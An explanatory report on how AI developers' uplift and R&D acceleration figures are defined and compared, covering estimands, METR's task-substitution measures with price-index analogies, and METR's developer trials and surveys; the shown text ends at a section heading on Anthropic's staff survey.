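# Comparing AI uplift figures from different developers

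## What an uplift figure measures, and when two figures can be compared

Uplift is the change in what a person or organisation achieves because an AI system is available, relative to a stated baseline without that system. The baseline might be a student with only the internet, a programmer with last year's model, or a research group as it worked in 2021. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publish figures on the effects of AI mainly in two areas. The first is AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI models, where a large uplift could mean that AI is speeding up the development of its successors. The second is misuse, above all the help a system could give an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon.

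There is no common definition of uplift, and each company decides what to count. Two figures are comparable when a difference between them reflects a difference in uplift and not in how each company defined it.

### Ratios, differences and shares

Two hypothetical studies each compare 1,000 people working without AI to 1,000 working with it. On a hard laboratory task, 2% succeed without AI and 4% with it. On an easier task, 40% succeed without AI and 60% with it. AI doubles the success rate on the hard task and multiplies it by only 1.5 on the easier one. But it adds only 2 percentage points on the hard task (20 more people succeed), compared with 20 points on the easier one (200 more people). A company that ran both studies could truthfully call either effect larger, depending on whether it reported ratios or differences.

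Ratios also depend on how hard the task was without AI. Because a success rate cannot pass 100%, the ratio can reach 50 when the starting rate is 2%, but only 2.5 when it is 40%. The choice of ratio matters too. Medical trials often report an odds ratio, which divides successes by failures in each group and then compares the groups. The odds ratio is about 2.04 for a rise from 2% to 4% on the hard task and 2.25 for a rise from 40% to 60% on the easier one. The ratio of success rates ranks the two tasks in the opposite order, at 2 for the hard task and 1.5 for the easier one.

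Whether the difference or the ratio is more useful depends on the purpose. Estimating how many more people could complete a dangerous procedure requires the difference, multiplied by the number of people who would try. A ratio suits ordinary repeated work, where a factor of two means twice as much work done in the same time.

Automation share, the fraction of work that AI performs or leads, is a different kind of quantity. It has no baseline, so by itself it doesn't show how much faster or better the work as a whole goes. For example, AI could have drafted 90% of the laboratory plans for the hard task and 30% of those for the easier one without anyone succeeding more often than before.

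### The six choices

Six choices define what an uplift figure measures: who receives the help, which system they use and what access they have to it, the baseline, the set of tasks, the outcome measured, and the summary statistic.

An uplift figure depends on who was tested. AI may help a novice a great deal and an expert hardly at all, so the average for a mixed group can depend on the proportion of each. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that proposes standards for experiments on how AI affects people's performance, warns against vague labels such as "users" or "workers". It asks researchers to specify participants' expertise in the field and their familiarity with AI tools.

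Uplift also depends on the system tested. The same model may help much more with its safeguards switched off or with better tools, and developers sometimes measure models that outsiders cannot use. A recent example comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported about twice the productivity gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

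Suppose that 10% of novices complete a procedure with the internet alone, 25% with last year's model and 30% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points against the internet and 5 against last year's model, and both numbers are correct. Many companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise further safeguards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many thresholds don't specify whether the human in the comparison already has AI. A baseline can also change during a study. If people in the group without AI secretly use a free chatbot, the measured uplift shrinks even though the tested system is just as helpful.

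A task basket is the set of tasks, with their quantities, over which a study adds up its results, usually time savings. The quantities matter as much as the tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision) succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that consist of monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of tasks that consist of writing the software that serves models to users. For the same agents, an equal mix of the two would give an overall success rate of 52%, while a mix with nine monitoring tasks to every software task would give 74%.

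The choice of outcome can matter just as much. Speed uplift is the factor by which AI shortens the time needed for a given set of tasks. Value uplift is the factor by which AI raises the value of what a person produces, after they have changed which tasks they do. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants' median estimates were 3 times for speed uplift and 1.4 to 2 times for value uplift. METR had expected speed uplift to be higher. A person who can now make a chart in a minute will make many more charts, including some that nobody would have spent an hour on. METR also gave tentative reasons to doubt the size of these estimates, so the gap between speed and value is more informative here than either number.

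An uplift figure depends on how individual reports are summarized, as well as on the choice between ratios and differences. If four people report a doubling and a fifth reports a factor of 52, the mean is 12 and the median is 2. Coverage of METR's work at Anthropic shows how easily the summary statistic can be misreported. The Indian Express reported that staff on average rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says they work up to 12 times faster, which presents the figure as a maximum instead of an average, and as a measure of speed instead of productivity.

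### The estimand, and what makes two figures comparable

Statisticians call the complete specification the estimand. It is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, and researchers define it before they choose how to estimate it.

Even a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, leaves open which effect, or estimand, an uplift figure measures. Suppose a trial gives 100 people access to a model, only 60 use it, and using it raises their chance of success by 30 percentage points. That 30-point effect among users is the treatment-on-the-treated effect. The effect of offering access, averaged over all 100 people, is 0.6 × 30 = 18 points, and is called the intention-to-treat effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats these as distinct estimands and recommends that researchers report them separately.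 The 18-point figure describes what happens when a company makes a model available to such a group, while the 30-point figure is closer to the effect on a determined person who will certainly use it.

Writing out both estimands is also the practical way to check whether two figures are comparable. Where the estimands differ, a reader has to know how much that element changes the result before interpreting the gap between the figures. *The AI Productivity Measurement Problem* applies this idea to seven evaluations of AI coding tools. One controlled trial reported that experienced developers were 19% slower with AI, while a field experiment reported 26% more completed tasks. These results can both be true because the trial measured time per task and the field experiment counted finished tasks. The paper explains most of the apparent contradictions in the literature this way. That is plausible,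 but when studies also differ in their participants and tasks, sorting them by outcome shows only that the results are compatible, not which difference produced the gap.

### From one task to the rate of AI progress

Researchers measure uplift at four levels: a single task, one person's work, a whole organisation, and the rate at which AI improves. A figure at one level does not convert directly into a figure at the next, because each broader level depends on factors that the narrower measurement leaves out.

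How much AI speeds up a person's work depends on both the speedup on each task and the share of the job that task takes up. If a researcher spends half the week coding and half on reading, planning and discussion, and AI makes only the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. In general, if coding takes up a fraction *c* of the time and AI speeds it up by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*). Even instantaneous coding would only double this researcher's speed, because the other work would still take half a week.

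That formula assumes that people keep the same mix of work, and they do not. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, tried to convert the eightfold rise into researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies one researcher's total effective output, including work other than coding. A reader of Kwa's note considered the limiting case in which a researcher needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If the other work used to fill half the time, total code output can at most double.

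So an eightfold rise does not fit that picture. Either other work filled no more than an eighth of the week, or engineers now write code they would previously have gone without. Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, then applies standard economic models of how coding and other work combine. Under these assumptions, all the models give a researcher uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree. The inference from 8 times the code to more than 2 times the research depends as much on the economic assumptions as on the line count.

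An organisation's speedup also depends on limits that its members share, such as computing power. In OpenAI's account, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) summarises it, tasks that resist automation make up a growing part of researchers' workloads and could constrain progress, and computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that OpenAI has not shown that this effort yields 3.1 times the scientific output. The number of experiments per researcher rose, but so did the available computing power, and the data do not separate its effect from that of the agents. Infobae reports that METR similarly considered staff polls at Anthropic very weak evidence, partly because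 staff put little effort into their answers and partly because individual gains are not the same as acceleration of the whole company.

Acceleration is the ratio of the current rate of progress in AI capabilities to an earlier rate. More computing power, staff, data or new ideas can all raise it, so the part that comes from the use of AI, called AI-attributable acceleration, must be estimated separately. METR's assessment of one company reports that staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive, while benchmark scores over the same period grew 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR did not find these figures in conflict. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's summary (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that develops better AI). The summary describes the interviews and surveys as consistent with AI doubling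 the pace of progress, though "challenging to interpret". Treating the 12 as the company's acceleration would overstate it by a factor of about six.

### Objections to the word "uplift"

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a label for studies. The word presupposes that access to AI improves performance, when it may have no effect or make performance worse, and that expectation can bias how researchers design, analyse and report a study. The paper prefers "treatment effect", which assumes no direction. It also objects to the common name "human uplift study" because it doesn't specify the design or the estimand.

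The paper also criticises leading organisations for using "uplift" in contradictory ways. RAND, an American research institute, uses the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, applies it to studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it mainly in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but does not define a method. According to the paper, OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant a change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

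The paper's evidence on the two companies dates from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's use of the word "uplift" has changed since then. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI calls uplift "jagged" after listing how often its agents complete various research tasks on their own. This usage is closer to the share of tasks that are automated than to a change in what people achieve.

In place of "human uplift study", the paper recommends a formula with four blanks: a randomised trial of the effect of [AI system] on [human outcome] for [population], compared with [counterfactual]. "Counterfactual" is another word for the baseline. An invented example is the effect of a chatbot without safeguards on the rate of successful cell cultures, for first-year biology students, compared with the internet alone. The formula leaves out the task basket and the summary statistic. The paper also gives a longer template,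 which adds the task, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, and the period of the study. It treats a claim that doesn't fit this template as a likely overreach.

The proposal is useful mainly as a checklist. It covers only randomised trials, and according to the paper, the framework has not yet been tested in a pilot or in a systematic review by other researchers. Defining uplift as a change, which can be negative, also easily answers the objection about direction and keeps a word that companies and governments already use.

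### Five headline figures from 2026

None of the figures in the table comes from a randomised trial, so none can fill the four blanks. The three percentages, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, have no baseline. The baseline for Anthropic's multiple of 12 is the staff's own guess at how they would work without AI. The baseline for its other multiple, 1.9, is the earlier growth of a capability index, which gives each model a single score combining its results on many benchmarks (standard tests).

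| Figure | Level | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AI generates 75% of new code at Google | Organisation (code only) | None |
| Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D | Organisation (research work) | None |
| OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours | Single task | None; the human hours only set the size of the task |
| Anthropic staff rate themselves about 12 times as productive | One person | The same person's work without AI, as that person imagines it |
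| Anthropic's capability index grows 1.9 times as fast | Rate of AI progress | The growth of the same index before October 2025 |

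## How the choice of tasks changes the result: METR's three definitions

People change their mix of work once they have AI, so anyone adding up time savings must choose whether to count the tasks people did before or the tasks they do now. METR's May 2026 post *Task Substitution and Uplift* works out the consequences of this choice and distinguishes three measures of uplift.

METR uses "old tasks" for what a person would do in a typical day without AI, such as an average workday in 2021. "New tasks" are what the same person does in a typical day once AI is available, whether or not each task involves AI. For each kind of task, let t₀ be the hours one unit takes without AI and t₁ the hours it takes with AI. Let x₀ be the number of units in the old day and x₁ the number in the new day. Then, summing over all kinds of task:

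uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

Both are speed uplifts and differ only in the task basket. METR's third measure, uplift in value, is the value of the new day's output divided by the value of the old day's. Calculating it requires a value function, a rule that gives a single number to any mix of finished tasks. For a company, this could be profit.

### Documents and pull requests

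METR's example is a software engineer with an eight-hour day who writes documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code, submitted for review). Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. METR assumes the value of the day is √(number of documents × number of pull requests), so a day spent on only one of the two is worth nothing.

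To maximise value, the engineer splits the time equally. With *h* hours on documents and 8 − *h* on pull requests, the value without AI is √(*h*(8 − *h*)), which is highest at *h* = 4. AI doubles the number of pull requests per hour, which multiplies this expression by √2, so the best split is still four hours each. The engineer produces four documents and four pull requests without AI, and four documents and eight pull requests with it.

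- Uplift on old tasks: (4 × 1 + 4 × 1) / (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) = 8/6 ≈ 1.33, or +33%.
- Uplift on new tasks: (4 × 1 + 8 × 1) / (4 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) = 12/8 = 1.5, or +50%.
- Uplift in value: √(4 × 8) / √(4 × 4) = 5.66/4 ≈ 1.41, or +41%.

METR then considers a larger change, in which a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document still takes one hour. The engineer again spends half the day on each, completing four documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and four of each with it.

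- Uplift on old tasks: (4 × 1 + 0.8 × 5) / (4 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 8/4.8 ≈ 1.67, or +67%.
- Uplift on new tasks: (4 × 1 + 4 × 5) / (4 × 1 + 4 × 1) = 24/8 = 3, or +200%.
- Uplift in value: √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) = 4/1.79 ≈ 2.24, or +124%.

If AI makes pull requests *s* times faster, the same steps give 2*s*/(*s* + 1) for old tasks, √*s* for value and (1 + *s*)/2 for new tasks. The last row of the table applies these formulas to a much larger speedup.

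| Speedup on pull requests | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 5 times | +67% | +124% | +200% |
| 50 times | +96% | +607% | +2,450% |

As with the researcher who spends half the week coding, the old-task figure can never reach +100%. The new-task figure has no upper limit, so the choice of basket of tasks matters more as tools improve unevenly across tasks.

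### Why the figures come in this order

Economists know this problem from measuring the cost of living. When some prices fall more than others, shoppers buy more of what has become cheap, and a statistician has to choose which shopping basket to price. A Laspeyres index divides the cost of the old basket at new prices by its cost at old prices. A Paasche index does the same for the new basket. With p for prices and q for quantities:

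Laspeyres = Σ p₁q₀ / Σ p₀q₀

Paasche = Σ p₁q₁ / Σ p₀q₁

With hours in place of prices, uplift on old tasks is 1 divided by the Laspeyres index, and uplift on new tasks is 1 divided by the Paasche index. When pull requests take half as long, the Laspeyres index is 6/8 = 0.75 and the Paasche index is 8/12 ≈ 0.67.

In 1924 the Russian economist Konüs defined a true cost-of-living index, which compares the lowest cost of reaching the same standard of living at old and new prices. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) explains that the Laspeyres index is generally too high by this measure, because it ignores shoppers' freedom to switch to cheaper goods. The Paasche index is generally too low, because a shopper facing the old prices would not have bought the new basket.

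For the engineer, the old-task figure is too low and the new-task figure is too high. The old day's output is worth 4 under METR's value function. Repeating the old tasks with AI takes 6 hours, but the engineer could produce the same value in 5.66 hours with 2.83 documents and 5.66 pull requests. The true saving is therefore 8/5.66 ≈ 1.41, more than the old-task figure of 1.33. The new day's output is worth 5.66. Repeating the new tasks without AI would take 12 hours, but the engineer could produce the same value in 11.31 hours with 5.66 documents and 5.66 pull requests. That gives 11.31/8 ≈ 1.41 again, less than the new-task figure of 1.5.

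These calculations define value uplift by the hours needed to reach a fixed value, and they give the same result as the ratio of values calculated earlier. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical note that accompanies METR's post, proves that the two methods always agree if doubling the quantity of every task doubles the value. Under that condition, value uplift lies between the old-task and new-task figures.

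The condition is strong, since it requires that an engineer with twice as many hours would do twice as much of everything. Diewert calls the equivalent assumption about households fairly restrictive and says that evidence on how spending changes with income contradicts it. Without the condition, the old-task figure is still a lower bound on the saving at the old day's value, and the new-task figure is still an upper bound on the saving at the new day's value, but those two savings can differ. The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002), a report on the US consumer price index, warns that a Laspeyres index usually exceeds a Paasche index but does not have to.

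### The geometric mean, and why it fits so well here

If neither basket has a better claim than the other, an average of the two results is an obvious compromise. *CPI Theory Chapter 1 Introduction* (2021) makes this argument for the Fisher index, the geometric mean of Laspeyres and Paasche:

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

For the engineer, the geometric mean of the two speed figures exactly equals the value figure. Both are √(4/3 × 3/2) = √2 ≈ 1.41 when pull requests are twice as fast, and √(5/3 × 3) = √5 ≈ 2.24 when they are five times as fast.

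The match between the geometric mean and the value figure depends on METR's choice of value function. Diewert shows that the Fisher index is exact when value is the square root of a weighted sum of quantities multiplied in pairs, and √(documents × pull requests) is a simple case of this. If value is instead (√documents + √pull requests)², one kind of task can more easily replace the other. With pull requests five times as fast, the best day without AI consists of 6.67 documents and 0.27 of a pull request, worth 9.6. The best day with AI is still four of each, now worth 16. The old-task figure is 8/6.93, or +15%, the new-task figure is still +200%, and the value figure is 16/9.6, or +67%. The geometric mean of the two speed figures is +86%, which is higher than the value figure.

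The same new-task figure of +200% can therefore go with a true gain of +124% or +67%, depending on how well one task substitutes for another. Diewert adds that the Fisher index and closely related indexes give nearly the same answer when prices and quantities change little. A fivefold fall in the time for one task is a large change, so a developer that published both speed figures would give readers a useful range but no reliable midpoint.

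### When the order can reverse

The ordering also assumes that people divide their time to get the most value, and that they know how much time AI saves them on each task. METR doubts that either holds exactly. People act on the savings they perceive, and they may spend time on a tool that is slow today because they expect to benefit from the practice later. Employers also find it hard to give people the right incentives to be productive. METR adds that there is no standard way to divide a day into tasks.

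Suppose AI makes the engineer's pull requests twice as fast, but the engineer wrongly believes it helps with documents instead and switches to six documents and four pull requests. This takes the full 8 hours (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5). The same work would take 10 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 10/8, or +25%, compared with +33% on old tasks. Value rises from 4 to √24 ≈ 4.9, so the true gain is +22%, lower than both speed figures.

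Diewert considers the same objection to price indices, that households may not have consistent preferences, let alone pursue them at the lowest cost. He replies that experience shows they buy more of what becomes much cheaper. This defence also applies to AI when the time savings are large and obvious, such as when an agent takes minutes to write a program that used to take a week. It is weaker when AI saves a few minutes on some tasks and adds a few to others.

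### Cadillac tasks

A "Cadillac task", in METR's phrase, is one that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would have taken without AI. Such tasks push the new-task figure far above the value figure. Cunningham and Whitfill report, for example, that one of them began building apps for his own use with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app at the first attempt. The apps would previously have taken him months, but they added only modestly to the value of his work.

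Suppose someone uses AI to build an app in 2 hours that would have taken 200 hours without it, and they would have given up at most 5 hours of free time to have the app. The new-task measure gives a saving of 198 hours. The old-task measure gives zero, because the person built no such apps before. The true gain is 3 hours, which is the 5 hours they would have given up minus the 2 they spent. Cunningham and Whitfill show that the new-task measure can overstate the gain by any factor in such cases.

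If nobody did a task before AI, that proves only that the task was worth less than the effort it required. A research project that would have taken a team two years could still be worth nearly two years of work. The personal example is convincing because earlier AI tools, the code editor Cursor and the model Claude Opus 4, had already made apps easier to build. He still had not built any, so the apps must have been worth less than even that reduced effort. Most reports of new work made possible by AI lack this kind of evidence.

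Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common and suggest that these tasks partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest. They do not test this explanation.

### Two developers with the same gain

Two hypothetical AI developers, A and B, have the same tools and the same true gain of +124%. As in METR's example, all their engineers complete pull requests five times as fast with AI. Developer A takes a list of tasks from its 2021 records, measures how long its staff now need for them, and reports +67%. Developer B takes the tasks its staff finished last month, asks how long those tasks would have taken without AI, and reports +200%.

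A reader who ranked the companies by these figures would conclude that B gained three times as much as A, although the entire difference comes from the basket of tasks. Even a reader who knew which basket each company had used could not rank them from the figures alone. Under METR's assumptions, that reader could conclude only that A's gain is at least 67% and B's is at most 200%, so A could have gained more than B.

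Companies are more likely to end up with B's method, because recent work is in their logs and employees remember it, while few companies have a detailed record of how long each kind of task took in 2021. If a company asks staff how much longer their recent work would have taken without AI, it gets a new-task figure that rests on their guesses. The National Research Council points out that for consumer prices the old basket is more convenient, because a statistical office can keep repricing it without waiting for new data on what people buy.

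### Testing an estimate for the whole economy

METR applied its distinction to an estimate in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory. Tamkin and McCrory sampled 100,000 chatbot conversations with Claude and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with AI. By these estimates, AI cut the time by about 80%, a speedup of 5 times.

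To extend the result to the US economy, Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US database that lists what people in each occupation do. They weighted each task by its share of working time and wages, and assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the sample. They concluded that universal adoption of current models over ten years would raise labour productivity growth by 1.8% a year.

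METR reduces the calculation to two numbers: people regularly use Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and it makes those tasks 5 times as fast. The logarithmic gain is 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177, which METR gives as roughly 17%. As an ordinary percentage, the gain is about 19%, which matches growth of 1.8% a year compounded over ten years.

The logarithm already allows for some change in what people do, so the estimate isn't necessarily the lower bound that METR says one might expect when the weights come from old tasks. The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up productivity gains across an economy. Cunningham and Whitfill explain that using the theorem this way assumes that when a task takes 1% less time, people do 1% more of it. The share of time spent on each task then stays constant, and people do five times as many of the tasks that AI speeds up.

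With METR's two numbers, the strict old-task formula gives 1 / (0.89 + 0.11/5) ≈ 1.10, or +10%. If time shares stay constant, the new-task formula gives 0.89 + 0.11 × 5 = 1.44, or +44%. The published estimate lies between these results because it measures value and assumes people respond in a particular way.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) varied that assumption using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one task with another as their relative costs change. The original estimate, a gain of 1.8 percentage points a year, corresponds to an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, where the tasks that AI does not speed up hold back the rest, the gain falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points. At 1.5, where workers can concentrate on the tasks that AI speeds up most, it rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

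When Appel and colleagues multiplied each time saving by the rate at which Claude completed the task successfully, the 1.8 points fell to 1.2 for chatbot conversations and to 1.0 for use through Anthropic's programming interface, mostly by businesses. Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). The choice of tasks had a larger effect. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a sample of one million conversations, a cutoff they chose because it reproduced the earlier result. Without the cutoff, the estimate would have been roughly 5 points a year.

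METR's main objection is that all these versions assume AI speeds up every instance of an O*NET task equally. Each O*NET task is a group of many different tasks. One, for example, covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and other documents. Claude may well write a memo from supplied source material 5 times as fast as a person, but that does not mean all the document work people did before AI would go 5 times as fast. People may have shifted towards the kinds of memo that Claude writes well, while the total time they spend on documents stays about the same. The estimate would then combine speedups on new tasks with weights based on old ones.

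If only a tenth of the old work in each group can go 5 times as fast and the rest gains nothing, the calculation becomes 0.11 × 0.1 × ln 5 ≈ 0.018, a gain of about 2% instead of 17%. The conversations with Claude would still show a fivefold speedup, because people would bring Claude mainly the work it speeds up. METR therefore thinks the 17% is probably too high, though it does not measure how much people have shifted within each group. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that their method assumes the savings are reliable averages over all instances of a task, and that people probably bring Claude the instances where they expect it to help most. Measuring the error would require timing a random sample of the work within each group, including work that nobody brought to Claude.

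## Timed work and self-reports: METR's trials and the developers' staff surveys

A direct way to measure how much time AI saves is to time people on comparable tasks with and without it. METR did this from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, and the developer recorded how long the work took.

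METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers who did the tasks believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so they misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points.

The trial is out of date as evidence about coding tools, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. People still cite it for the gap between felt and measured speed, usually when a company's staff report large gains. This gap is the best-known reason to distrust self-reports, but it comes from only 16 developers, and METR knows of no other study that collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

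### A trial that developers no longer wanted to join

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned, and METR recruited 47 others from a more varied set of projects, some of them smaller or less mature. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed uplift |
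|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both later estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals also include zero effect. METR calls the data an unreliable signal and only very weak evidence of how much the effect has grown since early 2025. It still thinks AI probably speeds these developers up more than it did then, but it bases that judgement on conversations with participants, the kind of evidence its first trial had cast doubt on.

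METR distrusts the estimates mainly because the trial was missing the developers and tasks that AI helps most. A growing share of developers declined to take part, saying they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

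METR's trials can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it would speed up most. In a hypothetical case, a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, METR would measure no saving. Random assignment can't correct this, because METR can randomise only the tasks that developers submit.

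METR argues that the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. This argument holds only if the missing tasks are not extreme. In the invented case, one task in ten accounts for the entire saving. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour between the two trials, which probably drove some people away, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

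Other problems arose after METR had assigned the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest tasks, the remaining tasks make working without AI look quicker than it is. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so it was unclear how many hours they spent on each task. Some also said the finished work differed in quality, for example in how much documentation they wrote.

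METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true effect. This is convincing for the people and tasks missing from its data, because their absence lowers the estimates. But unclear reporting of hours could raise or lower the estimates, depending on whether developers count time spent waiting for an agent.

### Why the control group gets more expensive

As AI tools improve, software developers lose more time when a trial has them work without AI. Suppose a developer submits ten tasks that would each take an hour with AI, and the trial randomly assigns five of them to be done without it. If AI makes the work 1.2 times as fast, those five tasks take one extra hour. If AI makes it five times as fast, they take 20 extra hours. Researchers must then pay more or accept a sample of people and tasks for which AI makes little difference. METR expects trials to become more expensive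 for this reason.

METR lists several possible remedies. Shorter, more intense experiments at higher pay might persuade more people to comply. Researchers could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, which stops people withholding tasks but leaves the choice of basket to the researchers. In METR's own trials, the developers chose their tasks without knowing whether they could use AI. METR thinks the resulting basket probably lies between what people would do without AI and what they do with it, which makes the result harder to interpret as uplift on either. A third remedy is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each person always or never works with AI. Nobody can then hold back particular tasks, but even more people may refuse to join, and the experiment detects small effects less reliably.

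METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates time savings without a control group. A researcher collected one month of Claude Code sessions from seven METR technical staff, and a language model estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The researcher had only 34 tasks with known times to check those estimates against.

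The transcripts have the opposite flaw to the trial, which lost much of the work that AI helps with most. They contain only work that people brought to AI, so METR expects the transcript method to overstate uplift. METR also expects this because staff mostly do tasks they specialise in, and so would have needed less time without AI than a typical engineer.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

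From February to April 2026 METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They had programmed for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months. The survey measured value uplift in three ways. Respondents estimated:

- how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
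- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them;
- what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI.

A fourth question concerned speed, or how much longer their tasks would take without AI.

Someone who believes that AI exactly doubles the value of their work should answer the three value questions with two months, two copies and one half. The medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR designed the months and fractions questions to give nearly equivalent answers, and was surprised by how far they differed. It expected the copies question to give the highest numbers, because dividing one person's job among several people wastes effort, but the answers did not clearly show this. A change of wording can therefore move the median by a factor of up to about 1.4, even when the quantity is meant to stay roughly the same.

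The median speed figure was 3 times. METR had expected speed to exceed value because of Cadillac tasks. If a researcher spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, that alone raises the week's speed figure to 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger. The median speed figure is less stable than the others because it can change depending on how strictly METR filters out poor responses.

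METR also asked respondents the same question about value for three dates. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 (in retrospect), 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027 (a forecast). METR notes that the 1.3 matches what developers in its first trial believed around that time, but those developers were slower with AI when METR timed them. The match suggests that people remember their beliefs about early 2025 fairly well, but it isn't evidence that those beliefs were correct.

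### What the consistency checks can detect

METR gave respondents penalty points for answers that were hard to reconcile, such as reporting that AI raised speed but lowered value, or claiming more experience with coding agents than with language models of any kind. The most common problem was shares of working time that added up to far more than 100%. About a third of respondents received no points, and METR removed the 10 worst of the original 359 responses. Answers to the different value questions correlated moderately with each other.

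Such checks catch carelessness and confusion but not sincere mistakes. Someone who wrongly believes that AI doubles their output will give matching answers to all three value questions. METR makes the same point about its own data and adds that respondents may have guessed it would compare their answers.

METR also looked for evidence outside the questionnaire. Seven people had reported gains of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the claims of two more because their descriptions did not fit what it knew of AI agents. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as more output than as more value. It had too little information to judge the last two. These seven cases are weak evidence about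 a typical respondent who reports a doubling, but they are a reason to be careful with averages that a few very high answers can raise.

METR's own employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group. Their answers may be more accurate because they know from the 2025 trial how easily people overestimate AI, or they may have overcorrected and given estimates that are too low. AI may also help less with their work, or they may have less freedom to move to tasks where it helps more. METR weakly favors the first explanation, but the survey can't distinguish it from the others.

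The sample is another weakness. METR found participants through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's professional contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. The medians come from people willing to finish a long questionnaire about AI, who may have stronger views on it than most programmers.

### What Anthropic asked its staff

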